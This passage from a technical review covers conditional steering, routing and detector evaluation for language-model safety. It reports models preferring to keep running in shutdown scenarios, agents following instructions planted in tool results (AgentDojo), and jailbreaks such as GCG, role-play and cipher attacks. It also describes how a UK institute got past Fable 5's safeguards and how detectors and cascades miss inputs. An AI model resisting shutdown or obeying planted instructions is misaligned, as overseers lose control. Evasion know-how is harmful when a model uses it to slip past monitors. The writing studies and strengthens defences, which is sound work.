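Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of examples of unwanted and wanted text, and σ₀ is the standard deviation of the AUROC expected from chance alone. With 700 examples of each, σ₀ is 0.0154, so the test keeps neurons with an AUROC below 0.39 or above 0.61. With 5,000 of each, as in the toxicity experiments, the limits narrow to 0.46 and 0.54.

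The *posterior test*, m_post, runs at every token. It models a neuron's values in each class as a bell curve and steers the neuron only if its current value is more probable under the unwanted class. For instance, if a neuron averages 2 in toxic text and 0 in harmless text, with equal spread, the test steers it at 1.4 but not at 0.6. This assumes the two classes are equally common. Where toxic text is rare, giving it a lower prior probability would make the test steer less often.

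Under the same limits on lost ability as in the DSAS comparison, DSAS alone reduced the share of toxic continuations in Gemma 3 4B from 6.52% to 3.52%. Adding the separability test lowered it to 2.06%, adding the posterior test instead lowered it to 1.26%, and adding both lowered it to 0.48%. The 0.48% figure is probably somewhat optimistic, because Fereidouni and colleagues chose the cut-off of 7 by comparing results in this setting. They used the same cut-off in other settings, including Qwen 3 1.7B, where the full method reached 2.32%, compared with 4.06% for DSAS alone.

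### Spending a budget of tokens

Eshraghi, Gondara and colleagues (2026), in *Right Token, Right Time*, fix both the vector and its strength and vary only the tokens that receive it:

h'_t = h_t + m_t·αv, with m_t = 0 or 1

One approach is to set a budget p, the fraction of tokens to steer, and calibrate every trigger to it. A simple trigger measures how far each token's hidden state points towards the wanted behaviour, and steers the tokens that score lowest. It considers each token alone, so it treats a brief dip in the score the same as a long drift away from the target.

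The second trigger, CLABS, also takes recent tokens into account. It computes an error e_t, the gap between the target alignment and the current one, and a running average ē_t of recent errors. It then steers with probability

p_t = p₀ + κ₁·e_t + κ₂·ē_t, limited to between 0 and 1

For example, suppose p₀ = 0.2, κ₁ = 0.1 and κ₂ = 0.2. A token with an error of 1 gets a steering probability of 0.34 if the running average of errors is 0.2, and 0.50 if it is 1.

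At the smallest budgets, both triggers changed behaviour two to three times as much as random selection or triggers based on the model's uncertainty. When the aim was to make text fearful or sad, CLABS achieved 89–92% of the effect of full steering while steering about half the tokens. It also reduced fluency much less. In Gemma 2 2B, with a vector against toxicity, perplexity was 23.0 without steering, 23.9 with CLABS at a budget of one half, 30.2 with random selection at the same budget, and 41.2 with every token steered.

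A budget controls how often the trigger fires, but a rate of 20% can mean a fifth of the tokens in every reply or all the tokens in a fifth of the replies. The main tests used only prompts on which steering was wanted. They show that the triggers fire on useful tokens within a reply, but not whether they avoid firing on prompts that should not be steered.

### Training the trigger itself

The probes in DSAS learn to recognise a class of text. Hsu, Beaglehole and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models*, instead train the trigger on the behaviour it should produce. Their method, CLAS, keeps the steering vector d fixed at each layer ℓ and learns an affine function, a weighted sum plus a constant, that sets its strength at every token:

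h'_ℓ = h_ℓ + α_ℓ·d_ℓ, with α_ℓ = w_ℓ·h_ℓ + b_ℓ

The strength has no upper limit, and a negative strength pushes the model away from the behaviour. Training freezes the model and adjusts only w and b to make example replies more probable. Ten prompts with replies were enough for each task. On 11 tasks, including step-by-step arithmetic, translation and refusal, Qwen 2.5 7B averaged 86.5% with CLAS and 65.1% with the best constant strength. Averaged over four models, the largest gains were in avoiding repetition, where accuracy rose from 58.5% to 93.8%, and in arithmetic, from 42% to 76%. Refusal of toxic requests did not improve, at 94.5% with CLAS and 95.0% with constant strength.

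The trigger can cause much of the effect that might be attributed to the vector. With a random direction in place of d, constant steering scored 32.0% in the same Qwen model, but CLAS scored 72.4%. A good result from a trained trigger is therefore weak evidence that the steering vector represents the intended concept.

Gurgurov, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Activation Steering Across Languages and Behaviors with Contextual Gates*, extend CLAS to several behaviours at once, such as answering in German and in a formal style. They add the interventions together:

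h'_ℓ = h_ℓ + Σ_a α_ℓ^(a)·d_ℓ^(a)

Triggers trained separately work less well together, because each receives hidden states that the others have changed at earlier layers. Training them jointly addresses this. Across nine models and 126 pairs of a language and a behaviour, the average score was 49.6% for constant strengths, 64.8% for separately trained triggers and 82.5% for jointly trained ones. Asking for both the language and the behaviour in the prompt scored 72.4%. Joint steering still reduced accuracy. In two Llama models, the average across four knowledge tests was 70.7% without steering, 63.9% with joint triggers and 41.6% with constant strengths.

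### Why a learned trigger can stop acting

Gurgurov and colleagues found they needed a safeguard against triggers that shrink to minimal strengths or never fire. The usual training loss could produce this outcome because it measures how well the model predicts each token of an example reply, given all the correct tokens before it. Once several German words are in the context, the model will predict more German without steering, so steering barely reduces the loss. Steering too strongly can also worsen predictions that were already good. If steering helps only with the first few tokens, the average loss over the whole reply may be lowest at a strength near zero. In real use, however, the model has to produce those first German words itself.

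The safeguard is an *anchor term*, which penalises strengths far from a fixed value α*:

loss = prediction loss + λ·average of (α − α*)²

For α*, they use the constant strength that worked best for the model. To see the effect, suppose the prediction loss near its minimum is (k/2)(α − a)². Here a is the strength that fits the examples best, and k measures how quickly the loss grows away from it. The combined loss is lowest at

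α = (k·a + 2λ·α*) / (k + 2λ)

Suppose the examples favour a strength a of 0.2, the anchor α* is 4 and λ is 0.03. If k is 0.02, the examples hardly constrain the strength, so it settles at 3.05 and the trigger stays active. If k is 2, the strength settles at 0.31, close to the value the examples favour. The anchor therefore has the most influence where the training data only weakly constrain the strength.

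Removing the anchor made results substantially worse, but weighting it too heavily would also do harm. The average of (α − α*)² equals the squared distance of the mean strength from α* plus the variance of the strength, so the anchor also penalises variation, and a very large λ would turn the method back into constant steering. The anchor acts only on training examples, all of which show the wanted behaviour, so it cannot train the trigger to stay off when it should, and it does not guarantee that the trigger will act on a new kind of input.

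A different loss can instead make a trigger act on every input. When the DSAS researchers trained their probes and steering operation together, rewarding only the change from toxic to harmless text, the strengths rose to nearly 1 for every input. They fixed this by adding harmless examples and penalising any change to the average hidden states of those examples. A developer who wants a selective trigger has to include both inputs that should activate it and inputs that shouldn't in training, or at least when choosing settings.

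### What replaces the firing rate

A scaled intervention almost always applies some strength, so counting the inputs on which it acts says little. The useful measurement is the distribution of applied strength, reported separately for inputs that do and do not need the intervention. Recall and the false-positive rate then become functions of a strength a:

R(a) = share of inputs needing the intervention that receive at least a

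F(a) = share of other inputs that receive at least a

For a hard switch, R(a) equals ordinary recall at every a above zero, up to full strength. For a graded trigger, R(a) falls as a rises. Running an always-on arm at several strengths can show which values of a matter.

Evaluators should report how intervention strength varies across prompts, as well as its average. Suppose one system applies a strength of 2 to every harmful prompt, and another applies 4 to half of them and 0 to the rest. Both average 2, but if refusal requires a strength of 3, the first system never succeeds and the second succeeds half the time. For methods that act token by token, evaluators should also state how they summarise strength over a reply, such as by its maximum or by the share of tokens above a threshold. Because hidden states differ in size between layers and models, they should give the length of the added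 vector relative to that of the hidden state h.

Zhao and colleagues come close to this kind of report, giving the mean strengths on Llama 3.1 8B for each kind of jailbreak and for three sets of harmless prompts. The refusal strength averaged 0.13 to 0.22 for most attacks and 0.08 to 0.09 for harmless prompts. (The −0.21 listed for one role-playing attack is probably a misprint, since attacks at nearly the same position received about +0.2.) But GCG attacks, which use an automatically optimised string of text, received only 0.08, the same as harmless prompts. The cancelling strength did differ, averaging 0.01 for GCG and 0.22 to 0.32 for harmless prompts, so reporting either strength alone would have been misleading.

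### Comparing the methods

The studies differ considerably in what they report about the trigger itself.

| Source | What the trigger adjusts | Evidence of how much it acted |
|---|---|---|
| *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* | Strength at each token and layer | Calibration of the probes; strengths shown for sample texts |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two strengths for each prompt | Mean strengths for attacks and for harmless prompts |
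| *AlphaSteer* | The whole added vector | Distribution of vector lengths for harmless and malicious prompts |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | Which neurons to steer | None; toxicity or concept removal, and retained ability |
| Hsu and colleagues | Strength at each token and layer | None in the main results; task accuracy and effects on other tasks |
| Gurgurov and colleagues | Strength for each behaviour, token and layer | Strengths for sample cases; how triggers act together |
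| Eshraghi and colleagues | Which tokens to steer | Measured share of tokens steered |
| *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* | Smallest sufficient strength | Recall, false positives and accepted interventions |

The shutdown study shows why the extra figures are useful. Its detector fired on 72 of 96 held-out shutdown scenarios and on 8 of 96 others. The researcher presented each scenario with its two answers in both orders, which gave 84 cases where the detector had fired and the model preferred to keep running. The system found an acceptable strength in only 2 of them, so steering limited it much more than detection did. No answer changed in the unrelated scenarios, but this is weak evidence that the system is selective, because it rarely changed any answers at all.

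Results for the same method can also differ between studies because the studies test different things. Hsu and colleagues found DSAS no better than constant steering in most of their comparisons. In Qwen 2.5 7B, DSAS scored 67.7% against 65.1% for constant steering with one kind of vector, and 64.6% against 66.3% with another. They point out that its probes learn when to steer, not which strength works best. Their main test also contained only prompts on which steering was wanted, so withholding it on some prompts could do little to improve the score. The DSAS paper also measured damage to ordinary text, which withholding steering reduces.

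A larger disagreement concerns CAST. *AlphaSteer* and *AdaSteer*, which share three authors, both used it as a baseline on Gemma 2 9B. In one study, CAST raised the share of AIM role-playing attacks blocked from 0% to 91%, but in the other it raised the share only from 6% to 8%. CAST blocked 80% of cipher attacks in the first study and none in the second. Neither comparison includes how often CAST's trigger fired, so it is unclear whether the trigger stayed off in the second study or the vector was too weak to produce a refusal.

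## Routing inside a model and between models

A router intervenes by changing the path that a request takes. Inside a model, it selects which parts of a layer process a token, and between models, it selects which model writes the answer. In both cases the user gets a reply that looks normal, so a broken router can be harder to notice than a broken refusal.

### Choosing experts for each token

In a standard transformer layer, every token passes through the same feed-forward network. A *mixture-of-experts* layer contains several such networks, the experts, and a small router that picks a few of them for each token. Mixtral 8x7B, an open model from the French company Mistral, has eight experts in each layer and uses two at a time. The router multiplies the hidden state h by a matrix W to get one score per expert, and the layer adds up the outputs of the k experts with the highest scores:

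s = Wh

output = Σ g_i·E_i(h), summed over the k highest-scoring experts

E_i(h) is the output of expert i. The softmax function converts the selected experts' scores into the weights g_i, which are positive and add up to 1. Suppose four experts score 2.0, 1.0, 0.5 and −1.0, and the layer uses the two highest-scoring. Experts 1 and 2 run, with weights of 0.73 and 0.27.

Training adjusts W so that the whole model predicts text better. Nobody labels which expert a token needs, so this router is not trained to detect anything a developer has defined. But some experts may be more active when the model behaves in a certain way, and a developer can look for them and switch them on or off.

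Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues (2025) do this in *Steering MoE LLMs via Expert (De)Activation*. They run a model on pairs of texts that show opposite behaviours, such as safe and unsafe replies, and compare how often the router selects each expert:

d_i = selection rate of expert i in safe text − selection rate in unsafe text

If the router selects an expert for 30% of tokens in safe replies and 12% in unsafe ones, d_i is 0.18. The method switches an expert on by raising its score just above the highest in the layer, and switches it off by lowering its score below the lowest. In the four-expert example, switching off expert 1 leaves experts 2 and 3, with weights of 0.62 and 0.38. Switching on expert 4 instead gives experts 4 and 1 about half the weight each. The largest safety gain across six models and 11 benchmarks was 20%.

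These changes apply to every input, as in plain steering. A developer could make them conditional by running a detector first. The evaluator would then need to know how often the trigger fired and how often the intervention changed which experts the router selected. If the router already selects a safety-related expert on most harmful prompts, forcing that expert on will change little on those prompts and a lot on harmless ones.

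### Asking a language model when the probe is unsure

Routing can also improve the detector itself. A probe is very cheap, but a language model that reads the whole request may judge difficult cases better. Kramár and colleagues combine the two in a *cascade*, which has two thresholds on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, the system treats the request as harmless
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, it asks a language model and uses that verdict
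- if s ≥ τ₂, it treats the request as an attack

On the same ten hypothetical cyberattack prompts, with τ₁ = 0.35 and τ₂ = 0.80, the system passes the prompts about the sorting bug, the translation and the soup without further checks. It flags the ones about the password thief and the neighbour's router, and sends the other five to the language model. If the model classifies all five correctly, recall is 100% with no false positives, which no single threshold could achieve on these prompts.

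The researchers compared detectors by a weighted average of their errors on the test sets, giving the most weight to false alarms on ordinary traffic. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a mid-sized Google model, had an error of 2.04% when it judged every request. The larger Gemini 2.5 Pro had an error of 2.21%, and the small Flash-Lite had 3.71%. The probe they selected had an error of 2.64% and cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as a language model. A cascade that sent 8% of requests to Flash had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone.

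The cascade could beat both of its parts because they make different mistakes. Flash wrongly flagged 14.09% of harmless security questions, compared with 6.71% for the probe, but the probe missed about twice as many attacks that unfolded over several turns as Flash did. Beyond a certain point, sending more requests to Flash increased the error because the system was then replacing probe verdicts with less accurate ones from Flash.

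Kramár and colleagues put the cost of a cascade that outperforms Flash at about one fiftieth that of Flash alone. If all requests cost the same, sending 8% of them to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as Flash alone. The two figures may describe different threshold settings, or the requests sent to Flash may have been much shorter than average. An operator should therefore measure cost on its own traffic rather than infer it from the share of requests sent on.

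The improvement in accuracy is less certain than the saving. Most of the settings had overlapping confidence intervals, and the researchers chose the best ones using the test data. They consider selecting them this way harmless because they varied only one parameter.

A cascade also has a blind spot at its lower threshold. Its recall is

R = P(s ≥ τ₂) + P(τ₁ < s < τ₂)·R_m

where both probabilities are shares of the attacks, and R_m is the language model's recall on the attacks that reach it. An attack that scores below τ₁ never reaches the language model, however good that model is. Testing the language model on a full set of attacks would therefore overstate what it adds. The evaluator has to count the attacks that the probe dismisses on its own.

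Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes a related design that the company uses against cyberattacks. A probe screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a trained language model. The system then combines both results to decide whether to block the conversation. Unlike in the Gemini cascade, a high probe score does not lead directly to a block, but a low score still ends the check.

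### Whether anyone notices a broken router

OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 as a fast model, a slower reasoning model and a router that chose between them. The router was out of service for part of the launch day, and users got weaker answers without an error message. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the next day that the fault had made GPT-5 seem much less capable, and promised to make it clearer which model was answering.

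People noticed because this router was supposed to send difficult requests to the stronger model. If the trigger stops firing in a safety router that switches to a weaker model, users get better answers and have no reason to complain. The operator will learn from complaints that a trigger fires too often, but can't rely on them to find out that it has stopped firing.

GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI released in February 2026, came with a safety router of this kind. OpenAI sent requests that it suspected of being cyberattacks to the older GPT-5.2. GPT-5.2 is also a capable coding model, so a developer whose request was wrongly flagged would probably get working code, perhaps of slightly lower quality. The developer would need a record of which model answered to know that a switch took place, because a single answer of that sort wouldn't show it.

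### The invisible safeguard in Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, which only selected partners could use, but with extra safeguards. Anthropic wrote in its launch announcement that requests flagged for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or *distillation* (using a model's outputs to train a competitor) would be switched to Claude Opus 4.8, and that users would always be told when this happened.

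A fourth safeguard, against helping other developers build frontier language models, worked differently. According to the original system card, which the software developer Willison (2026) quoted the next day, it would not be visible and would not switch models. It would instead make Fable 5 less effective through methods such as prompt changes, steering vectors, or parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small number of extra weights. This was conditional steering, or something close to it, in a widely used commercial product.

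Anthropic estimated that the safeguard would affect about 0.03% of traffic, Fortune (2026) reported. That average is a poor guide to how often the safeguard would affect a particular user, because it was aimed at work such as building pretraining pipelines and designing AI chips. It could have fired on most requests from someone who did that work and on none from nearly everyone else.

Hiding such a safeguard can make it harder to evade, because a visible switch shows people which wordings trigger it and lets them rephrase until they get through. But when the switch is hidden, honest users can't recognise a false positive, report it or take the work elsewhere, and they may rely on a deliberately degraded answer. To an outside evaluator, the model would have seemed bad at this kind of engineering. Comparing it with Mythos 5 could have exposed the difference, but few outsiders had access to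 Mythos 5.

Anthropic itself could make that comparison, and in one check it found that early prototypes of the safeguard had the side effect of causing repeated reasoning failures, which the company described as apparent distress in the model. It then tracked signs of distress in the model's outputs and hidden states. The launched version showed no increase over the model without the safeguard.

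After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced the safeguard with a visible switch to an Opus model. The revised system card of June 11 describes the original safeguard only as modifying the model's capabilities at runtime.

### What users and evaluators can observe

The Claude apps now show a notice for each switch and a label showing which model answered. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* adds two details that matter for testing. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so text the user never typed can cause a switch. After a switch, the conversation stays on the Opus model until the user changes it back.

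Developers who use the API, the interface through which programs call the model, have to look for other signs. By default, the API refuses a flagged request and does not switch models. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the refusal arrives as a successful response with status code 200, so monitoring that looks for errors will miss it. The response gives "refusal" as the stop reason and usually names a category, such as "cyber" or "bio". A test program that reads only the text would find an empty or incomplete answer and might mark it wrong.

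If the developer turns on fallback, the response names the model that answered, marks the point of the handover and lists every attempt. Later turns in the same conversation can go straight to the fallback model for about an hour. Those turns carry no handover marker, because no model declined them. Counting markers therefore measures how often the trigger fired, and can understate how often the fallback model answered. For example, if the trigger fires on the second of ten turns and the last eight go straight to Opus, the fallback model, only one turn (10%) has a marker but Opus answered nine (90%).

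| Case | What the user or developer could observe |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 on launch day | Weaker answers |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | An ordinary answer, written by an older model |
| Fable 5, original safeguard on frontier model development | Nothing; a weakened answer from Fable 5 itself |
| Fable 5 in the Claude apps | A notice and the name of the model that answered |
| Fable 5 through the API, no fallback | A refusal code, usually with a category |
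| Fable 5 through the API, with fallback | The answering model's name, a handover marker and a list of attempts |
| The same, on later turns | The answering model's name and a list of attempts, but no marker |

The models that receive flagged requests have changed since the launch. For Fable 5.2, the current model as of December 2026, most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity requests to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*. API customers still have to set up fallback themselves.

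Flagged requests go to different models depending on the subject, because the receiving model only has to be less dangerous in that subject. Opus 5 can take biology requests because it is less capable than Fable 5 at long biology research projects. Opus 5's own flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* lists a similar arrangement for Opus 5.5, which also sends requests about frontier model development to Opus 5. Both Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 block attempts to extract their private reasoning instead of rerouting them.

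### How often the switch fires

At launch, Anthropic reported that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. The rate per request was probably much lower, because a session can contain many requests. For example, if each session had 20 requests and each request independently had a 0.25% chance of triggering the safeguards, they would trigger in about 4.9% of sessions.

The rates varied widely between test sets. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, reports that the testing firm Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back in about 8% of the tasks in its general index, mostly science questions. Another firm, Vals AI, found that the model refused nearly all questions on biology and cybersecurity. The other test figures here come from Anthropic's system card.

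| Inputs | Share on which the switch fired |
|---|---|
| Ordinary sessions at launch | under 5% |
| Artificial Analysis's general index | about 8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, coding tasks on a command line | 20.9% |
| Conversations in which an investigator model sought help with misuse | over half |
| ExploitBench, attacks on a browser engine | 99.3% (407 of 410) |

The ExploitBench figure comes closest to measuring recall, because every task requires a working exploit. But nobody tried to hide the purpose of these runs. When the UK AI Security Institute attacked the safeguards, it found a way within hours to get answers to single questions about exploiting software. About two days later, it could sometimes get through several steps of a longer attack, but not reliably through a complete one.

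The firing rates have since fallen. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an August update reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. For cybersecurity, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports 60% fewer false positives. Part of that second improvement came from a policy change. Fable 5.1 may now search for software vulnerabilities, though not write exploits for them, so requests for such searches no longer count as needing the intervention. Neither figure shows whether recall stayed the same, since a drop in fallbacks can mean fewer false alarms, more missed attacks or both.

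### What the receiving model changes

The always-on arm is simple to run for a router because the evaluator just sends every input to the receiving model. Anthropic's system card gives the necessary results for both Mythos 5 without safeguards and Opus 4.8, the receiving model. On a test of writing working exploits for flaws in the Firefox browser, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts and Opus 4.8 in 8.8%. On CyberGym, which asks a model to reproduce known vulnerabilities from a description, they scored 83.8% and 78.1%. A trigger that fired every time would therefore prevent most of the Firefox exploits but make little difference on CyberGym.

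Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 performs almost exactly like Opus 4.8 on cyber tasks because the classifiers fired consistently, and it reports no separate scores. This conclusion does not rest on a test of the combined system. On ExploitBench, the safeguards fired after an average of 27 turns. If Opus 4.8 takes over at that point, it can use whatever the stronger model has already worked out, so its task is different from starting afresh. In the launch tests, Anthropic had Fable 5 block flagged requests instead of passing them on, and the model made no progress. This suggests that the early turns achieved little on their own, but it does not show how much they would help Opus 4.8.

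Terminal-Bench is one test for which all three scores are available: 88.0% for Mythos 5, 82.7% for Opus 4.8 and 84.3% for Fable 5 with its switch. If the 20.9% of trials that fell back were a random selection, and Opus 4.8 did as well on them as it usually does, Fable 5 should have scored

0.791 × 88.0 + 0.209 × 82.7 = 86.9%

The actual score was 2.6 points lower. The flagged tasks may have been harder than average, or Opus 4.8 may have done worse when it took over partway through. Some of the gap could also be chance. Running both models from the start on only the flagged tasks would help separate these explanations.

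Outside testers scored the switch to Opus 4.8 in different ways. Artificial Analysis included the Opus answers in Fable 5's score, so the score reflects what a customer would receive. Vals AI published one score calculated that way and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The difference between its two scores shows how much of the first came from Opus 4.8. Neither score measures how well Fable 5 would have done on the flagged tasks.

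### Handing over in the middle of an answer

*Trajectory-Triggered Sparse Collaborative Decoding* (Trivedi, Surineni and colleagues, 2026) examines handovers between models during an answer in more detail, aiming to save money. A small model writes most of the solution to a problem. When a trigger fires, a large model adds a short passage, and the small model continues from there.

Uncertainty about the next token, an obvious trigger, hardly predicted whether the small model would get the answer wrong. On GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic problems, such signals had an AUROC of 0.47 to 0.53, where 0.5 is chance. A model can be confident in wrong reasoning, or briefly uncertain and then recover. The researchers therefore used about 85 features, such as slope, variation and extremes, to summarise how confidence had changed over the answer so far. A simple classifier on these features reached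 an AUROC of 0.86 for a complete answer.

A trigger that waits for the complete answer acts too late to redirect it. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the AUROC for predicting failure was 0.60 after 16 tokens and 0.82 after 128. Changing an early token affected the rest of the answer more often than changing a later one, so a handover could have the most effect early on, when the trigger has the least evidence. The system hands over when the predicted risk of failure passes a threshold. It also limits the number of handovers and enforces a pause after each one.

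Handing over to GPT-4o mini, the large model, raised the Qwen model's accuracy from 74.5% to 91.8%. Inserting passages at fixed points raised it to at most 86.5%. The handovers corrected wrong answers on 18.2% of the problems and made right answers wrong on 1.0%, a net gain of 17.2 percentage points that accounts for nearly all of the improvement.

On MATH-500, a harder set of problems, the results show that a handover can fail because the trigger is poor or because the model taking over is too weak. The trigger for a Qwen model with half a billion parameters was poor, with an AUROC of 0.57 after 128 tokens. With GPT-4o mini, the triggered system scored 5.5 points below the best fixed schedule. With the larger GPT-4o and the same trigger, it scored 7.0 points above. Part of this change came from the fixed schedule, which scored 3 points lower with GPT-4o, but the triggered system's accuracy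 also rose from 32.0% to 41.5%. Each result comes from 200 problems and has a standard error of up to 3.5 points, so the exact sizes of these differences are uncertain.

A model that performs better alone is not always better at taking over from a smaller model. GPT-4.1 solved more problems alone than GPT-4o, but in one comparison on GSM8K with the same small model and trigger, the system reached 79.5% with GPT-4.1 and 91.0% with GPT-4o. GPT-4.1 wrote 346 tokens per handover, compared with 123 for GPT-4o. Trivedi and colleagues found that the longer passages tended to overwrite the small model's work, including correct work.

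They propose using such handovers only if the trigger's AUROC after 128 tokens is at least 0.70 and the inserted passages are not much longer than the large model's usual answers. Their results suggest that the AUROC threshold is too strict. The largest gain on GSM8K, 20 points over the best fixed schedule, came with an AUROC of 0.69. On MATH-500, a small Llama model gained 11 points or more with an AUROC of 0.59. That model got 86% of the problems wrong on its own, so even a random trigger would mostly have fired on problems the model would have got wrong. The same trigger would do much more harm with a small model that was usually right.

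## Testing the trigger at the threshold it will use

A minimum AUROC, such as the 0.70 that Trivedi and colleagues propose for handovers, gives little information about how a trigger will behave. AUROC averages over every possible threshold, but a trigger in use has only one, usually a strict one because most inputs are harmless and every false positive has a downside.

Suppose 8% of harmless inputs score higher than every harmful input, and the rest score lower than every harmful input. The trigger's AUROC is then 0.92, but it fires on no harmful inputs at any threshold that keeps the false-positive rate below 8%.

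More generally, let A be the AUROC and R the recall at a false-positive rate of F. Recall is at most R up to that point and at most 1 beyond it, so A ≤ F·R + (1 − F), which rearranges to

R ≥ 1 − (1 − A) / F

At a false-positive rate of 5%, an AUROC of 0.96 guarantees a recall of only 20%, and an AUROC of 0.95 or less doesn't guarantee any recall above zero. At 1%, the AUROC has to exceed 0.99 to guarantee any. Most detectors do much better than these minimums, but an evaluator has to measure recall at the threshold to know how much better.

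### Four benchmarks with good AUROCs

In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested detectors on four benchmarks, using thresholds fixed before testing. For each benchmark, Gao fitted the detectors, then used separate calibration data to choose thresholds meant to keep false alarms below 5% or 10%.

Gao tested a detector on AgentDojo, a benchmark that gives an AI agent everyday tasks and plants hostile instructions in the tool results it reads. An agent based on Qwen 2.5 7B ran ten times on each case. Just after the agent read the planted instructions, the detector used the agent's hidden states to predict whether it would follow them. A case counted as a detection if the detector raised an alarm on at least one run in which the agent followed the instructions, and as a false alarm if it raised one on at least one run in which the agent did not. Many cases contained both kinds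 of run.

One detector, which averaged hidden states over the whole request, had an AUROC of 0.922. At a threshold fixed for a 5% false-positive rate, it detected none of the 38 positive cases. It also produced no false positives in the 75 cases that contained a safe attempt, so it would have scored perfectly on a test that measured only false positives.

The other detectors caught more than half of the positive cases but raised too many false alarms. Their thresholds were meant to give false alarms in 10% of negative cases, but the actual rates were 18.7% to 20.0% (14 or 15 of 75). For the detector with 14 false alarms, Gao calculated that so many would occur only about 0.2% of the time if the calibration and test cases came from the same distribution. The test cases therefore probably differed from the calibration cases in some way that raised the scores.

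| Benchmark and detector | AUROC | Recall, 5% limit | False alarms, 5% limit | Recall, 10% limit | False alarms, 10% limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes requests, combined | 0.957 | 64.2% | 0.7% | 74.2% | 2.3% |
| Refusals, combined | 0.935 | 71.9% | 2.4% | 78.2% | 9.1% |
| AgentDojo, average of tokens | 0.922 | 0% | 0% | 10.5% | 0% |
| AgentDojo, last token | 0.803 | 5.3% | 0% | 52.6% | 18.7% |
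| AgentDojo, combined | 0.799 | 2.6% | 0% | 57.9% | 20.0% |
| Web tasks, last token | 0.874 | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold | no threshold |

The "combined" detectors also use features of the visible text. The AUROC of 0.922 is calculated over single attempts, while the other AgentDojo figures are calculated over whole cases. This difference accounts for part of the gap between 0.922 and a recall of zero.

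The AgentDojo test was also small. Gao had set a minimum of 40 positive cases in advance, but the test produced only 38, so Gao labels the evidence insufficient. Two more cases would have raised the detector's recall to at most 5%. A bigger limitation is that the test covered only one agent model and one kind of attack.

The first two rows show that detectors based on hidden states can be useful. On both benchmarks, the combined detector caught more at the 5% limit than one that used only the text. But its recall was well below what most readers would expect from an AUROC of about 0.95.

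Comparing detectors by AUROC can also lead to the wrong choice. On the refusal benchmark, where the task is to predict whether a small Llama model will refuse a request, Gao refitted a detector to rank inputs well only where false alarms are rare. Its AUROC fell from 0.934 to 0.918, but recall at the 10% limit rose from 77.8% to 81.1%, with fewer false alarms. This shows that AUROC and recall can move in opposite directions. It does not establish a better way to fit detectors, because the test was exploratory, run after Gao had seen the earlier results, and a version for the 5% limit reduced recall from 71.9% to 57.4%.

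### False alarms add up over a task

An agent may call a model dozens of times during one task, and a false alarm on any call can interrupt it. If each harmless step has a probability p of raising an alarm, and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one alarm in n steps is

1 − (1 − p)^n

With p = 5%, this is 22.6% over five steps, 40.1% over ten (1 − 0.95^10) and 64.2% over twenty. To keep the rate for a ten-step task at 5%, the rate per step would have to be about 0.5%.

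Steps in the same task are rarely independent, though. As with conditions joined by "or", the combined rate depends on how much the alarms overlap. Here it could be from 5% to 50%, so an evaluator has to run whole tasks to measure it.

Recall can also build up over the steps of a task. If a trigger fires on 20% of harmful steps, independently at each step, it would catch at least one in 89% of tasks with ten harmful steps. But an attack whose wording gets past the detector once will probably do so again.

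Allowing more attempts also makes the threshold stricter, because it must exceed the highest of several harmless scores. When Gao counted only the first attempt at each AgentDojo case, the text-based detector caught 5 of 14 positive cases at the 5% limit. With all ten attempts, it caught 2 of 38. Gao made this comparison afterwards and the number of positive cases differs, but it shows that recall measured on single runs may not apply to an agent that can retry.

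### How many cases a threshold needs

Suppose an evaluator scores m independent harmless cases and sets the threshold at the highest score. The trigger would then have fired on none of them, but its true false-positive rate could still be above 5%. For that to happen, all m cases must have missed the highest-scoring 5% of the distribution, which has a probability of 0.95^m. To be 95% confident that the rate is no more than 5%, the evaluator needs

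0.95^m ≤ 0.05, so m ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.95 = 58.4

At least 59 cases are needed. The same calculation gives 29 cases for a limit of 10%, 299 for 1% and 2,995 for 0.1%, the rate at which Cunningham and colleagues set their earlier classifiers to refuse WildChat conversations.

With only 59 harmless cases, the threshold has to be set at the highest harmless score, where it may miss many harmful inputs. More cases allow a lower threshold. To meet a 5% limit on false alarms, Gao had to use the highest score for the high-stakes benchmark, which had 69 harmless cases. The second-highest was enough for AgentDojo, which had 100, and the twelfth-highest for the refusal benchmark, which had 372. Using the highest score helps explain why the high-stakes detector raised false alarms on only 0.7% of test inputs.

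The web benchmark had 23 independent harmless cases for calibration, too few to certify even the 10% limit on false positives. Gao's procedure then sets an infinite threshold, so the trigger never fires and its false-positive rate must be zero. Gao reports that no threshold could be certified instead of counting the zero as a success.

A certified threshold limits only false positives. To measure recall, the evaluator needs harmful cases, and similar arithmetic applies to them. If recall is R, the chance of missing n independent cases in a row is (1 − R)^n. Setting this to 5% gives an upper limit on recall after zero firings:

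R ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is close to −3. For 0 firings in 38 cases, it gives an upper bound on recall of about 8%, and the exact formula gives 7.6%. Gao's detector could therefore have a recall of a few per cent at that threshold, but its recall is almost certainly too low to be useful. Zero firings in ten cases would be much weaker evidence, since recall could still be as high as 26%. By the same calculation, a trigger that catches all 38 cases has a recall of at least 92%, with the same confidence.

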